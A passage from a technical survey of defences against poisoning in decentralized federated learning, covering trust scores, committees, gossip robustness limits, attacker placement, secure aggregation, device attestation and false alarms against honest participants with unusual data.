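The leader blends this rating with the previous trust score and subtracts a penalty if the parameters do not match the participant's published fingerprint. According to the text, participants below the cut-off get a cooldown period in which to improve, but the printed algorithm excludes them immediately.

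The rating is relative, so the participant furthest from the centre always gets 0, even when everyone is honest. Suppose three honest participants are at distances of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 from the centre. Their ratings are 0.17, 0.08 and 0. If an attacker at a distance of 10 replaces the third participant, the other two ratings rise to 0.90 and 0.89. The rating therefore works much better when there is an obvious attacker than when there is none.

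The main SwarmShield experiment used CIFAR-10 and three participants, one of them malicious. Justine and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.8 per cent under four attacks, but the attacks hardly affected the undefended model, whose accuracy was between 57 and 60 per cent with or without them. SwarmShield reached about 71 per cent accuracy under attack but only 58 per cent without one. Filtering out poisoned updates cannot explain why accuracy was higher with an attacker present, so something else must have differed between the runs.

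A later test with ten participants, three of them malicious, is more plausible. SwarmShield was two to three percentage points more accurate than plain averaging under each of three attacks. On heartbeat recordings with two classes, however, it sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. Under label flipping, accuracy was 41 per cent without SwarmShield and 2 per cent with it, so the defended model chose the wrong class for nearly every recording. Justine and colleagues explain that mislabelled recordings still look normal and produce updates that resemble honest ones.

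**Bouhaddi and Adi.** Each participant takes the median of its neighbours' models, parameter by parameter, and measures each neighbour's distance from that median. It then calculates

rating = exp(−distance/spread of the distances)

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × rating

where the spread is essentially the standard deviation. This rating, too, depends on the presence of an outlier. With neighbours at distances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 10, the ratings are 0.91, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.09, as one would hope. But if the fourth neighbour is honest and at a distance of 0.5, the spread shrinks to 0.07 and every rating falls below 0.01. A participant with only honest neighbours could end up learning almost entirely by itself.

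Colluding neighbours cause the opposite problem, because nearly identical poisoned updates can pull the median towards them and receive high ratings. Bouhaddi and Adi therefore add a collusion test with three conditions: the updates hardly vary, more than 60 per cent of neighbours have a trust score of at least 0.8, and the participant's own loss remains high. If all three hold, the participant gives its own model 95 per cent of the weight for ten rounds and then checks whether its loss has recovered. This test would miss a backdoor if the loss on ordinary data stayed low.

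They simulated 50 participants with an average of four neighbours each and followed one target participant over 200 rounds on uneven MNIST data. The table gives the share of malicious neighbours that the target detected:

| Neighbours of the target | Distance-based trust only | Full defence |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Over 65% | Over 90% |
| 40% colluding | 42% | Over 90% |
| All colluding | 18% | Over 90% |

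These results are the most relevant to decentralized learning because participants exchanged updates directly. But Bouhaddi and Adi do not report how often the target wrongly suspected honest neighbours, an important omission because the rating can fall to nearly zero without an attack.

In FedSAC, radio signals from several devices add up in the air, so the server receives only each cluster's sum and has to infer which devices are malicious from the clusters it rejects. A device's reputation rises when the server accepts its cluster and falls when the server rejects it. The size of each change depends on the device's weight and estimated contribution, and rejections count α times as much as acceptances.

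If the server has probability p of rejecting a cluster that contains an attacker, and all contributions are equal, the attacker's reputation falls on average only if the penalty α exceeds (1 − p)/p. The penalty must therefore exceed 0.25 at p = 0.8 and 2.33 at p = 0.3. A large penalty can also harm honest devices, which lose reputation when they share a rejected cluster with an attacker.

In FedSAC, the server has to know the number of attackers, M, because it treats the M devices with the lowest reputations as malicious. It gives those devices no weight, which freezes their reputations, so an honest device put in this group by mistake can leave only if another device falls below it. In simulations with 40 devices, six of them malicious, FedSAC was six to seven percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a similar method with random clusters. The simulations did not test the effect of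 a wrong estimate of M.

### Testing whether history helps

A test can measure the value of a trust history only if a participant's past behaviour helps predict its future behaviour. *Robust Zero Trust Architecture* (Pokhrel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines clustering, a blockchain and trust scores, but leaves the trust update as an unspecified function of the old score and the current context. The paper tests detection with ten devices, one to three of which are chosen at random as attackers in each of 20 rounds, so a device's record doesn't help predict whether it will attack next.

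The paper reports a mean detection rate of 73.6 per cent. In the eight rounds it shows, the system caught 11 of 17 attacks, or 65 per cent. Two of the printed rates do not match the devices listed beside them. The system also discarded three honest devices in those rounds, and the detection rate does not count these errors.

### Newcomers and new identities

A newcomer has no history, so the designer must choose a starting score. Bouhaddi and Adi start every neighbour at full trust, which conflicts with the zero-trust principle. A participant with four new neighbours gives each a fifth of the weight in the first round. The first poisoned update receives its full weight because the new rating affects only later rounds.

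A low starting score creates a trial period. In the Dirichlet scheme, its length depends on the prior weight. With a prior weight of 1, a newcomer with perfect ratings passes a trust cut-off of 0.5 after three rounds. Zhang and colleagues' examples use prior weights of 10, 20 and 30, which raise this to 13, 19 and 22 rounds. A long trial period delays attackers but also wastes honest contributions, and in a network of phones many participants may leave before it ends.

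The starting score also determines whether an attacker gains by returning under a new name. If newcomers start at full trust, an attacker can change its name every round and never lose influence. With a starting trust of 0.33 and a prior weight of 1, a newcomer needs three good rounds before it can poison one, and that bad round takes its trust below 0.5 again. An attacker that keeps changing its name can therefore poison only one round in four, so it does worse than an attacker that keeps its name, which can poison one in three.

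A low starting score does not stop an attacker from running several identities at once. Three established identities could take turns sending poisoned updates, so that one arrives every round while each identity poisons only every third round and keeps a trust score of at least 0.54. Feng and colleagues state that random regrouping in AdaptiveShield neutralises attacks with multiple identities, but they did not test this. Regrouping can separate the identities but does not reduce their number. To do that, the network has to make identities hard to obtain or tie them to something scarce, such as membership of a known hospital group.

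### Shared scores and false reports

Participants could detect attackers sooner by sharing their scores, but malicious participants can report false ones. Suppose a receiver's own trust in a neighbour is 0.2 and three colluding participants each report 0.9. The plain average of the four scores is 0.73, above a cut-off of 0.5. If the receiver gives its own score half the weight, the result is 0.55, which is still above the cut-off. With 70 per cent of the weight on its own score, the result is 0.41, which is below it.

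The same participants could also report falsely low scores for an honest neighbour. If the receiver's own trust is 0.8 and all three report 0.1, the plain average is 0.28, while a 70 per cent weight on the receiver's own score keeps the result at 0.59. The receiver therefore needs to rely mostly on its own evidence. This works well for established neighbours but not for newcomers, because the receiver has no evidence about them and reports would be most useful there.

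Weighting reports by the reporter's trust is only a partial solution. A participant earns trust by sending good updates, and it can keep doing so while lying about others. A separate score for the accuracy of reports would address this, but disagreement between reports does not always mean somebody is lying. Two neighbours that received different updates from the same attacker will report different scores in good faith. Neighbours with different data may also disagree honestly about how useful an update is.

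A coordinator that calculates everyone's scores has still more power. In SwarmShield, participants vote for a leader based on past trust scores, and the leader records new scores on a blockchain. The blockchain makes scores hard to alter later but does not show that the leader calculated them correctly. The experiments tested attackers who poisoned training data, but not a leader who falsified scores. AdaptiveShield chooses a server at random each round, which prevents any one server from staying in control, but if one server in ten were malicious, it would still combine the models and set the cut-off in about 15 of the 150 rounds. Feng and colleagues proposed verifiable computation as protection but did not evaluate it.

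Bouhaddi and Adi avoid false reports by having each participant use only the scores it has calculated itself. But every participant then has to discover each attacker separately, so an attacker can start with a clean record at each new neighbour.

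## Deciding where the checks run and what they may see

When every participant checks its own neighbours, participants repeat much of each other's work. Some designs therefore assign the checks to a committee or record the results in a shared ledger. These choices change whom participants must trust, how much data they send and how many others see each update.

### Neighbours, committees and ledgers

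If each of 50 participants checks the updates from its ten neighbours, the network makes 500 checks per round. A malicious participant gains little by checking badly, because its verdicts affect only its own model and it could send a poisoned update anyway. But an honest participant with few validation examples must rely on its own weak check.

With a committee, every participant sends its update to the same few members, who vote on it. A committee of five makes 250 checks, half as many as the neighbours would, but a committee of more than ten makes more checks than the neighbours. Each member has to check 50 updates instead of ten, and sees every update in the network.

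Because the committee decides by majority vote, attackers need most of its seats to admit poisoned updates everywhere and shut out honest participants. If 20 per cent of a large network is malicious and five members are drawn at random, attackers hold a majority in about 5.8 per cent of draws. With 15 members, this falls to 0.4 per cent. But if the network draws a new committee of 15 in each of 100 rounds, attackers still have about a 35 per cent chance of controlling at least one. A permanent committee avoids the repeated draws but gives attackers a fixed target.

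A shared ledger, such as a blockchain, is a record that many participants copy and can extend only by an agreed procedure. It stores the results of checks, but someone still has to run them. In Zero-X, for example, connected vehicles have to trust the security operators whose servers validate their updates.

A ledger is most useful against a sender that gives different updates to different neighbours. If each participant must publish one fingerprint of its update per round, every receiver can check the update it got against that fingerprint. A fingerprint takes only 32 bytes to store, while a model with 11 million parameters takes about 44 megabytes.

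| Placement | Whom participants must trust | Cost per round | Effect of a malicious checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every participant checks its neighbours | Nobody else | 500 checks, spread evenly | Harms mainly its own model |
| A committee of five checks for all | At least three of the five members | 250 checks, 50 per member | None in a minority, but a majority decides for everyone |
| A ledger records checks and scores | The checkers, and most of those who approve entries | The checks, plus a copy of every record for each ledger holder | Its false verdict stays on record and may mislead everyone |

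### How connections limit a defence

When participants check their own neighbours, the result depends on who those neighbours are. Suppose a participant's own value is 2.0 and its five neighbours send 1.8, 2.1, 12, 12 and 12, where the 12s come from attackers. The median of the neighbours' values is 12, so a rule that relies on a majority adopts the poisoned value. If the participant instead compared each value with its own, it could reject the three attackers and learn from the other two neighbours. If all five neighbours are malicious, no rule can help it learn from them, and the best it can do is reject every update and train alone.

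Rejecting neighbours also removes connections. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) analyses a method that identifies Byzantine neighbours and cuts them off. After that, the method mainly requires that the remaining honest participants can still reach one another. If a single link joins two groups of hospitals, one false alarm on that link stops the groups from learning from each other, even though every hospital still has plenty of honest neighbours.

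### The limit for robust gossip

In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) worked out how many malicious neighbours a network can tolerate. In gossip, participants repeatedly move their models towards those of their neighbours. In robust versions such as ClippedGossip, each participant calculates its difference from every neighbour and combines those differences with a rule that limits the influence of large ones.

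The limit depends on two properties of the network. The first, b, is the largest total weight of malicious neighbours around any honest participant. If every link has a weight of 1, b is simply the largest number of such neighbours. The second, μ₂, is the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the links, and it is low when the honest participants form groups with few links between them. One round of gossip multiplies the average squared distance between the honest models and their original average by at most

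1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb)

where η is the step size and ρ measures the error of the combining rule. The models are certain to get closer to that average only if μ₂ is greater than 2ρb. Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee robustness beyond a certain weight of malicious neighbours, and that this limit matches their guarantee for some combining rules.

In a complete graph with 20 honest participants, μ₂ is 20. At ρ = 1, the network tolerates nine attackers, just under a third of all participants, which agrees with the known limit for complete graphs. The proposed practical rule has ρ = 2, so its guarantee covers only four attackers.

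Suppose the 20 honest participants form two groups of ten, and each is connected to everyone in its own group and to one participant in the other. Each still has ten honest neighbours, but μ₂ falls to 2. A single malicious neighbour per participant is then enough to remove the guarantee, even at ρ = 1, so an honest majority around every participant is not sufficient. If the two groups' models differ, each participant has one honest neighbour whose model differs from the rest, and cannot tell this neighbour from an attacker.

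Below the limit, the honest models converge over repeated rounds, but attackers can shift the value they converge on. In the complete graph with one attacker and ρ = 2, the bound allows the squared shift in the average to reach 1.25 times the initial variance of the honest models. Agreement among honest participants is therefore weak evidence that their model is good.

The limit covers the worst possible attack on any set of starting models, so BALANCE could still withstand particular attacks when half the participants were malicious.

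### Where the attackers sit

Researchers usually place attackers at random or in fixed positions. A study from September 2026 shows how much this can flatter a defence. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, let the attacker choose which participants to compromise. They score each choice by how much of the malicious participants' influence reaches the honest ones over T rounds:

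exposure = (1/number of honest participants) × sum of (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ over rounds t = 1 to T, honest i and malicious k

W is the table of weights that participants give each other, and its t-th power, Wᵗ, gives the weight that travels from k to i in exactly t rounds. Suppose five participants are connected in a line and give each neighbour a third of the weight. Over two rounds, an attacker has an exposure of 0.19 at the end of the line and 0.33 in the middle.

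Trying every possible set of attackers would take too long in a large network, so the researchers' algorithm adds attackers one at a time, always choosing the one that raises exposure most. It then tries swapping single attackers until no swap raises exposure further. The algorithm needs the map of connections but no training runs.

They simulated 50 participants, five of them malicious, learning MNIST digits from evenly distributed data for 30 rounds. The participants combined models by weighted averaging without a defence. The table gives the average share of triggered images that honest participants' models misclassified as the attacker wanted:

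| Network | Random placement | Most-connected participants | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups joined in a ring | 39% | 37% | 44% |
| A few hubs with many links | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Dense core with a sparse edge | 17% | 50% | 61% |
| Links only between participants close together | 32% | 29% | 49% |

Placement matters most in networks where a few participants are much better connected than the rest. But counting links is an unreliable way to find the most dangerous positions, since it did worse than chance in the first and last networks.

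Gabrielli and Tolomei then tested BALANCE with 20 participants, four of them malicious, on two of the networks from its original evaluation. With the attackers in their original positions, the backdoor succeeded on 39.2 per cent of triggered images in a random graph and 16.0 per cent in a ring. Moving the attackers raised these figures to 99.8 and 82.4 per cent. In some cases, the backdoor succeeded more often against BALANCE than against plain averaging.

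The filter in these tests was much looser than the one Fang and colleagues used. Its radius started at 1.5 times the norm of the receiver's model, compared with 0.3 times in theirs, and shrank more slowly. The results show that placement can defeat a loose distance check, but they do not show whether the stricter version would fail as badly.

A defender can use the same calculation to find the participants whose compromise would do the most harm, and give them more links or stronger security. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) points out that defences that set a limit on malicious neighbours assume attackers are placed at random. If attackers can choose their positions, every honest participant has to allow for the possibility that all of them are its neighbours, so it must clip many more updates and learns much less.

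### Networks whose neighbours change

If neighbours change every round, attackers cannot surround the same participant for long. But the network then needs a way to pick new neighbours, and attackers can manipulate the selection by flooding participants with the names of other attackers. Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) designed a defence for this setting in *GRANITE*.

Each participant keeps a permanent list of every name it has encountered. In each round, it sends its current list of neighbours to one neighbour and requests another neighbour's list, then adds any new names it receives to its permanent list. It has 20 places for neighbours, and a random ranking for each place determines which name on the permanent list fills it. The rankings change regularly. Each name appears on the permanent list only once, so an attacker gains nothing by sending the same name repeatedly.

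As participants discover more honest names, the share of attackers among their neighbours falls. Belal and colleagues calculate an upper limit for this share by assuming that everyone knows all the attackers' names from the start:

B/(B + C(t)), with C(t) = H − (H − C(0)) × exp(−αt/H)

B and H are the numbers of malicious and honest participants, C(t) is the expected number of honest names on the list after t rounds, and α is the rate at which honest names arrive. With 90 attackers among 300 participants and 42 honest names at the start, the limit falls from 68 per cent to about 43 per cent after 20 rounds and 31 per cent after 100. In simulations, the actual share came close to attackers' share of all participants within about 20 rounds.

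GRANITE uses this estimate to decide how many neighbours' models to treat as suspect. The number must cover all the malicious neighbours with high probability, such as 99.9 per cent. If 10 per cent of names belong to attackers, a participant with 20 neighbours expects two malicious ones, but the formula gives 12 suspects. At 30 per cent, it gives 19, the maximum allowed, and the number never falls. The formula is a cautious approximation. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives 7 and 13, so a participant could keep more honest models and still have 99.9 per cent protection.

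The main experiments used 300 participants, each with 20 neighbours, learning from MNIST digits and purchase records. The attackers combined flooding with two known poisoning attacks. With 10 per cent malicious participants on MNIST, GRANITE reached an F1 score of 93 per cent under one of the attacks, compared with 91 per cent for the most cautious version of BASALT, an existing neighbour-selection method. With 30 per cent malicious participants, GRANITE continued to learn while every version of BASALT failed. After 40 rounds with BASALT, about 60 per cent of honest participants were outside the largest group whose members could still reach one another.

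The researchers calculate that existing theory would require up to nine times as many messages, because it has to allow for attackers gathering around one participant. GRANITE doesn't yet have a proof that training converges. It also had trouble with one of its two main combining rules on the purchase records when 30 per cent of participants were attackers. It needs the number of attackers, or an upper limit on it, and assumes that attackers can't create fake identities. In an open network, an attacker could fill the permanent lists with thousands of new names.

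### Checking updates that must stay private

The checks described so far require access to each update, which may reveal something about the sender's training data. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates. For example, two participants can agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each altered update looks random, but the number cancels out in the sum.

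The total can hide an attack. In the five-neighbour example, the average of all five models, including the crude attacks D and F, is (2.94, 4.14, 0.32). This average is 0.35 from the receiver's model, closer than any single neighbour's model. A distance check on the average would therefore miss the attacks, and an accuracy check could not identify which neighbour caused a drop.

Cryptography can make a distance check possible without revealing individual updates. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, propose a method called ABBR, which uses two servers:

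1. Each participant splits every parameter into two random-looking shares that add up to the true value, and sends one share to each server. For example, it might split 3 into 10 and −7.
2. The servers agree on a random pattern of plus and minus signs and use it to compress their shares. As in SketchGuard, each compressed value is a signed sum of parameters. Each server can do this by itself because it only has to add and subtract.
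3. The servers jointly calculate the distances between the compressed models without revealing their shares to each other. This requires multiplication, which is expensive on shared values.
4. They apply a filtering rule, such as a version of Krum, and learn which updates it accepts.
5. If an accepted update is larger than the median, they shrink it to about the size of the smallest update, to limit the harm from any attacker that passed because of compression errors.
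6. They add up the accepted updates at full length and reveal only the combined model.

Compression makes the method much faster and reduces the data the servers exchange. With 32 participants and a model of about 11 million parameters, the servers compare only 2,332 values per participant. For a filtering rule called FLAME, this reduces the time per round from 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, to 133 seconds. The servers exchange about 3.7 gigabytes instead of 17,000. The researchers report almost the same resistance to attacks as without compression.

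Privacy depends on the two servers not colluding, since they could add their shares and read every update. They must also follow the procedure. A network without servers would have to give these roles to two participants that the others trust, such as two independent hospitals. ABBR covers only distance checks. To check accuracy in the same way, the servers would have to run every model on validation data under encryption, which would take far more computation.

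### Proving that the check was done correctly

A participant that relies on a committee or server to check its neighbours, rather than checking them itself, does not know how the checks were done. A zero-knowledge proof can help by showing that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the data used. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, presented in February 2026) applies such proofs to a server-based defence called CustodianFL.

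The server first compares each participant's model with the previous global model and with that participant's previous model, using cosine similarity. If every model passes, the server merges them. If any model fails, the server measures every model's distance from the previous global model and removes those whose distance is too far above the average.

To prove that it did this, the server first converts the calculation into additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Some operations need a workaround, such as square roots, for which the server supplies the answer and proves that it is correct. For example, it can prove that the square root of 20, rounded down, is 4 by showing that 20 lies between 4² and 5². The server then generates a proof of the whole calculation that anyone can verify.

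The proof is 128 bytes and takes 3 milliseconds to verify, so even a phone could check it every round. Generating it took 33 seconds for a small image model and 100 seconds for a larger one, but these times cover only one layer of each model. In the small model, that layer has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters, so an attacker could leave it almost unchanged and poison the rest. Han and colleagues also describe a version that checks the whole model to counter such attackers, but the reported times do not apply to it.

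A valid proof shows only that the server followed the rule, which may still be a bad one. For example, the default cut-off is half a standard deviation above the mean. If honest distances followed a bell curve, the second check would remove about 31 per cent of honest models whenever it ran. Participants also need evidence that the server used the models they sent, which could come from linking the proof to published fingerprints. The server still reads every update, so CustodianFL does not solve the privacy problem that ABBR addresses.

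### What device attestation adds

Attestation provides evidence that approved code ran on an approved device. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, December 2025) uses it in ZTA-FL, a design for industrial devices that learn to detect intrusions.

Each device has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a private key and records fingerprints of the software the device loads. Before every round, the device creates a token containing its identity, the time, a random number and the software fingerprints, and the chip signs it. A nearby server verifies the signature, checks that the token is recent and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. It also requires a trust score of at least 0.6.

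New devices start with a trust score of 0.7. A good round adds 0.02, while a failed attestation or a suspicious update halves the score. One failure always puts a device in quarantine, because even the maximum score of 1 would fall to 0.5. The device can return after passing five attestations in a row, which is easy for an attacker whose software is approved but whose data are poisoned.

Attestation adds little overhead. For 100 devices, it added 0.4 seconds to a round of 28.2 seconds, and 18.7 kilobytes of data per device. But it barely helped against poisoning; when 30 per cent of devices trained on flipped labels, accuracy was 67.8 per cent without any defence and 68.1 per cent with attestation alone. Also checking the updates, by comparing how much each model relied on different input features, raised accuracy to 91.4 per cent. The full system reached 93.2 per cent, but this fell to 78.4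 per cent when 40 per cent of devices were malicious and colluded.

The small effect is unsurprising, because approved software will train on whatever data it receives. If someone has changed the labels in a hospital's database or fed false readings to a sensor, the device can pass every attestation and still send a poisoned update. Only a check on the training data could find the cause. The token also contains no fingerprint of the update, so by itself it does not show that the approved code produced the parameters that arrived.

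Attestation is more useful for controlling identities. If each identity requires a separate approved chip, an attacker can't invent thousands of identities, which would support GRANITE's assumption that there are no fake ones. Attestation also makes it harder to replace the training program with one that calculates harmful parameters.

Singh and colleagues tested ZTA-FL with a software imitation of the security chip and estimate that real chips would add 5 to 15 milliseconds per attestation. Their design relies on a hierarchy of servers. In a decentralized network, each participant would have to verify its neighbours' tokens itself and keep an up-to-date list of approved software for every type of device those neighbours use.

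## Limiting false alarms against honest participants with unusual data

The checks can mistake an honest participant for an attacker wherever they run. In the five-neighbour example, C fails both the distance check and the accuracy check, but it could be an honest children's hospital sending updates to a receiver that mostly treats elderly patients.

### Why both checks fail on the same participant

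Uneven data affects the direction, size and measured accuracy of an honest update. The direction differs because each training example pushes the model towards that example's label and away from the others. A hospital with no cases of a disease only pushes the model away from diagnosing it, while one with many cases pushes the model towards that diagnosis.

The size differs because a model learns most from examples it gets wrong. With cross-entropy loss, an example raises the score of its correct label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. If p is 0.9 on common cases and 0.1 on C's rare ones, each rare case raises its label's score nine times as much as a common case does. Measured accuracy falls because few of the receiver's validation examples resemble C's patients.

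Because these effects have the same cause, failing a second check adds little evidence against C. Excluding C can also make the problem worse. If nobody merges C's updates, the other models stay bad at C's cases, and C's updates remain large while everyone else's shrink.

More rounds of checking don't solve the problem of false alarms against honest participants with unusual data. According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), when data are evenly distributed across participants, attackers can exploit only the random noise in honest updates. When data are uneven, reducing that noise helps little, because the differences between honest participants' data remain. *Fixing by Mixing* adds that no distributed algorithm can avoid some error when attackers are present and data are uneven, since a correct update from an honest outlier can look like a malicious one.

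### What the model loses without C

If only one participant has examples of certain cases, the others cannot learn those cases without its updates. *RSA* (2018) shows this with MNIST digits divided so that each digit belonged to two participants. When the four participants holding two of the digits were malicious, the best possible accuracy was about 80 per cent, because no honest participant had examples of those digits. If those four had been honest but wrongly excluded, the same limit would apply.

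Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured such losses on three medical datasets, each divided among four or six real hospitals or regions connected to a central server. For each simulated attack, a matching run left out the attacking hospital. In the heart disease data, Cleveland held 41 per cent of the training records. When it attacked a system that used the median rule, average accuracy fell by 18.8 points. But leaving Cleveland out lowered accuracy by 19.1 points, so the median had blocked the attack and the loss came from the missing honest data. A false alarm that excluded an honest Cleveland would have lowered accuracy just as much.

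Some rules exclude honest hospitals even when there is no attack. On skin lesion images from six centres, Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum scores best, gave one centre no influence. Accuracy at the worst-served centre was 37 per cent under Multi-Krum and 44 per cent under plain averaging.

The hospital with the most distant updates can be small or large. In the heart data it was Switzerland, which had only 30 training patients, and the robust rules gave it between half and two-thirds of its normal influence. In the skin data it was the largest centre, which held over half the images but received less than half of an equal share of influence under the median.

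Overall accuracy can hide the benefit of including C. Suppose children make up 4 per cent of the receiver's patients, and merging C's model raises accuracy on them from 60 to 85 per cent. Overall accuracy would rise by only 1 point, and a validation set of 200 patients would include about eight children. Malkani therefore recommends tracking accuracy separately for each hospital.

### When attackers are rare

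Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if few updates are malicious. In the simulations with 20 per cent malicious clients, ZT-FL-CADE flagged 81.3 per cent of malicious updates and 11.1 per cent of honest ones, by rejecting or weakening them. The table applies these rates to 1,000 updates:

| Share of updates that are malicious | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Honest share of all flagged |
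|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 163 | 89 | 35% |
| 5% | 41 | 105 | 72% |
| 1% | 8 | 110 | 93% |

The rates might not hold with fewer attackers. In rounds without attackers, the system flagged 8.6 per cent of honest updates, slightly fewer than under attack. At that rate, 91 per cent of flagged updates would still be honest when 1 per cent of all updates are malicious. To reduce that share to half, the system would have to flag only about 0.8 per cent of honest updates.

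A single flag is a poor reason to exclude a participant. If the flag is wrong, reducing the update's influence does less harm than exclusion, and the designer can add a further step before excluding anyone. Puppala gives the example of a heatwave that changes temperature and voltage readings, making honest devices look abnormal. When such a device asks for new software, the system can request fresh attestation, more validation data or a human review before it quarantines the device.

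An average false alarm rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among honest participants. A rate of 11 per cent could mean that the defence rejects about one in nine updates from each of them, or that it rejects every update from about a ninth of them and none from the rest. The second pattern is more likely when some participants have unusual data.

### Calibrating a cut-off and watching for drift

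To calibrate a distance cut-off, the receiver can measure the distances of updates in rounds it believes are clean, such as a pilot among hospitals that know each other. It should divide each distance by the norm of its own model, and treat early and late rounds separately because the distances of honest updates change during training. It then chooses a tolerable false alarm rate, finds the cut-off that gives this rate, and tests that cut-off on other clean rounds.

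Pooling all the measurements can hide the effect on C. Suppose the receiver has ten honest neighbours and records 20 clean rounds, for 200 measurements. Nine neighbours always stay below 0.2 times the receiver's norm, while C ranges from 0.30 to 0.40. A cut-off that flags the highest 5 per cent will flag ten updates, all from C, so the false alarm rate is 5 per cent overall but 50 per cent for C. Calibrating for the worst-affected neighbour would put the cut-off at 0.40.

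Ten neighbours are also a small sample, even if the receiver records many rounds from each. If an eleventh honest neighbour comes from the same population, there is a one-in-11 chance that its typical distance will be the largest of the 11. The receiver should therefore treat a newcomer's first flags as a possible sign that the cut-off is too tight.

The pilot may also have included an attacker, who could have raised the cut-off. To check, the receiver can recalculate the cut-off, leaving out one neighbour at a time. A large drop shows that the cut-off depends on a single neighbour, but that neighbour could be an honest outlier like C and needs further checking.

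Puppala set the cut-offs on validation data so that, without attackers, the system would quarantine fewer than 3 per cent of normal devices requesting software. On test data, it quarantined 2.6 per cent. But both sets came from the same synthetic data, so this result doesn't show that the cut-offs would still work if real conditions changed.

To notice such a change, the receiver needs to log every check, including those that updates pass, because the measurements of accepted updates may gradually approach the cut-off before any update fails. For each update, the log should record the sender, round, model version, distance, accuracy difference, cut-offs, decision and the rule that determined it.

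The receiver can then compare the number of flags with the number it expects. At a false alarm rate of 8.6 per cent, 200 honest updates should produce about 17 flags, with a standard deviation of about 4 if the errors are independent. Thirty flags would suggest something has changed. If they come from devices in one hot region, the weather may be the cause, but colluding attackers' updates can also shift together. The receiver should therefore investigate before it loosens the cut-off.

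### Alternatives to a single cut-off

An early remedy was to average updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, because averages differ less than individual updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proposed this after finding that existing rules failed to converge on uneven data even without attackers. But Malkani points out that the number of updates divided by the group size must exceed twice the number of attackers. With groups of two, this allows at most one attacker among five neighbours and none among four.

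More recent methods change what the receiver compares. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, compare each client with its own past. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, favour updates that are close to others but penalise those that are suspiciously similar. Two decentralized methods let each participant choose useful collaborators. They are DMTT, from Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, and LNTrust, from Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*. The researchers tested all four on uneven data, but only three against attackers:

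| Method | Setting | Attackers in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| KeTS | Central server | Six kinds of model poisoning, mainly with 20% of clients malicious |
| PRODIGY | Central server | Five attacks, with 10 to 30% of clients malicious |
| DMTT | Decentralized, with moving participants | Random noise and false lists of neighbours, with 10 to 80% of participants malicious |
| LNTrust | Decentralized | None |

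### Comparing a participant with its own history

In KeTS, every client starts with a trust score of 1. The server compares each update, meaning the change from the global model, with the same client's previous update:

new trust = old trust − 0.1 × (1 − cosine similarity + Euclidean distance)

If the cosine similarity is negative, the client's trust score falls to 0 and the client cannot return. The server also looks for gaps in the distribution of trust scores and merges only updates from clients above the highest gap.

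Suppose C's last update was (−0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and its new one is (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The cosine similarity between them is 0.94 and the distance is 0.1, so C's trust falls only from 1 to 0.984. C's distance from the other participants has no direct effect on its score.

The experiments used 100 clients with uneven data, 20 of them malicious. Without an attack, KeTS reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 61.3 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, almost exactly the same as plain averaging. Under each of the six attacks, it stayed above 82 per cent on MNIST and 60 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. FLTrust needed more than 2,000 clean examples on its server to match KeTS on MNIST, over three times as many as a typical client had for training.

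With KeTS, a participant that trains on flipped labels in every round looks honest because it behaves consistently. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge this serious weakness and suggest adding the median or trimmed mean to catch such attacks, but doing so would bring back the false alarms that KeTS avoids.

Participants also cannot regain lost trust. If C kept losing trust at the rate in the example, its score would reach 0 in round 64 even though it had done nothing wrong. Honest participants' scores remained stable in the 50-round experiments, but longer training might need a way to restore trust. A hospital that opens a new ward could send one update in a very different direction and be permanently excluded. A decentralized receiver could not use the formula directly, because it may not know which model its neighbour started from.

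### Suspicion of updates that are too similar

PRODIGY takes advantage of the fact that colluding attackers often send identical updates, while honest participants with uneven data rarely do. For n updates, f of them malicious, the server calculates two numbers for each update:

- Closeness is 1 divided by the sum of squared distances to the other updates, leaving out the f − 1 nearest and the f furthest.
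- Variety is the standard deviation of the update and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, divided by the norm of their mean.

The score is closeness times variety. The server discards the f updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest, weighted by score.

Suppose seven clients each send a single number, and two of them are attackers who both send 1.5:

| Update | Closeness | Variety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
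| 1.5, attacker (two copies) | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0, honest | 1.33 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| 2.2, honest | 0.93 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 2.5, honest | 0.71 | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| 2.9, honest | 0.40 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
| 4.0, honest, unusual data | 0.11 | 0.159 | 0.017 |

If the server filtered updates by closeness alone, it would remove the honest updates 2.9 and 4.0 and keep both attackers' updates. When it also uses variety, it removes both attackers' updates and keeps every honest one, although 4.0 gets only 8 per cent of the weight. But if the attackers send 1.4 and 1.6 instead, the server keeps both and discards 2.9 and 4.0.

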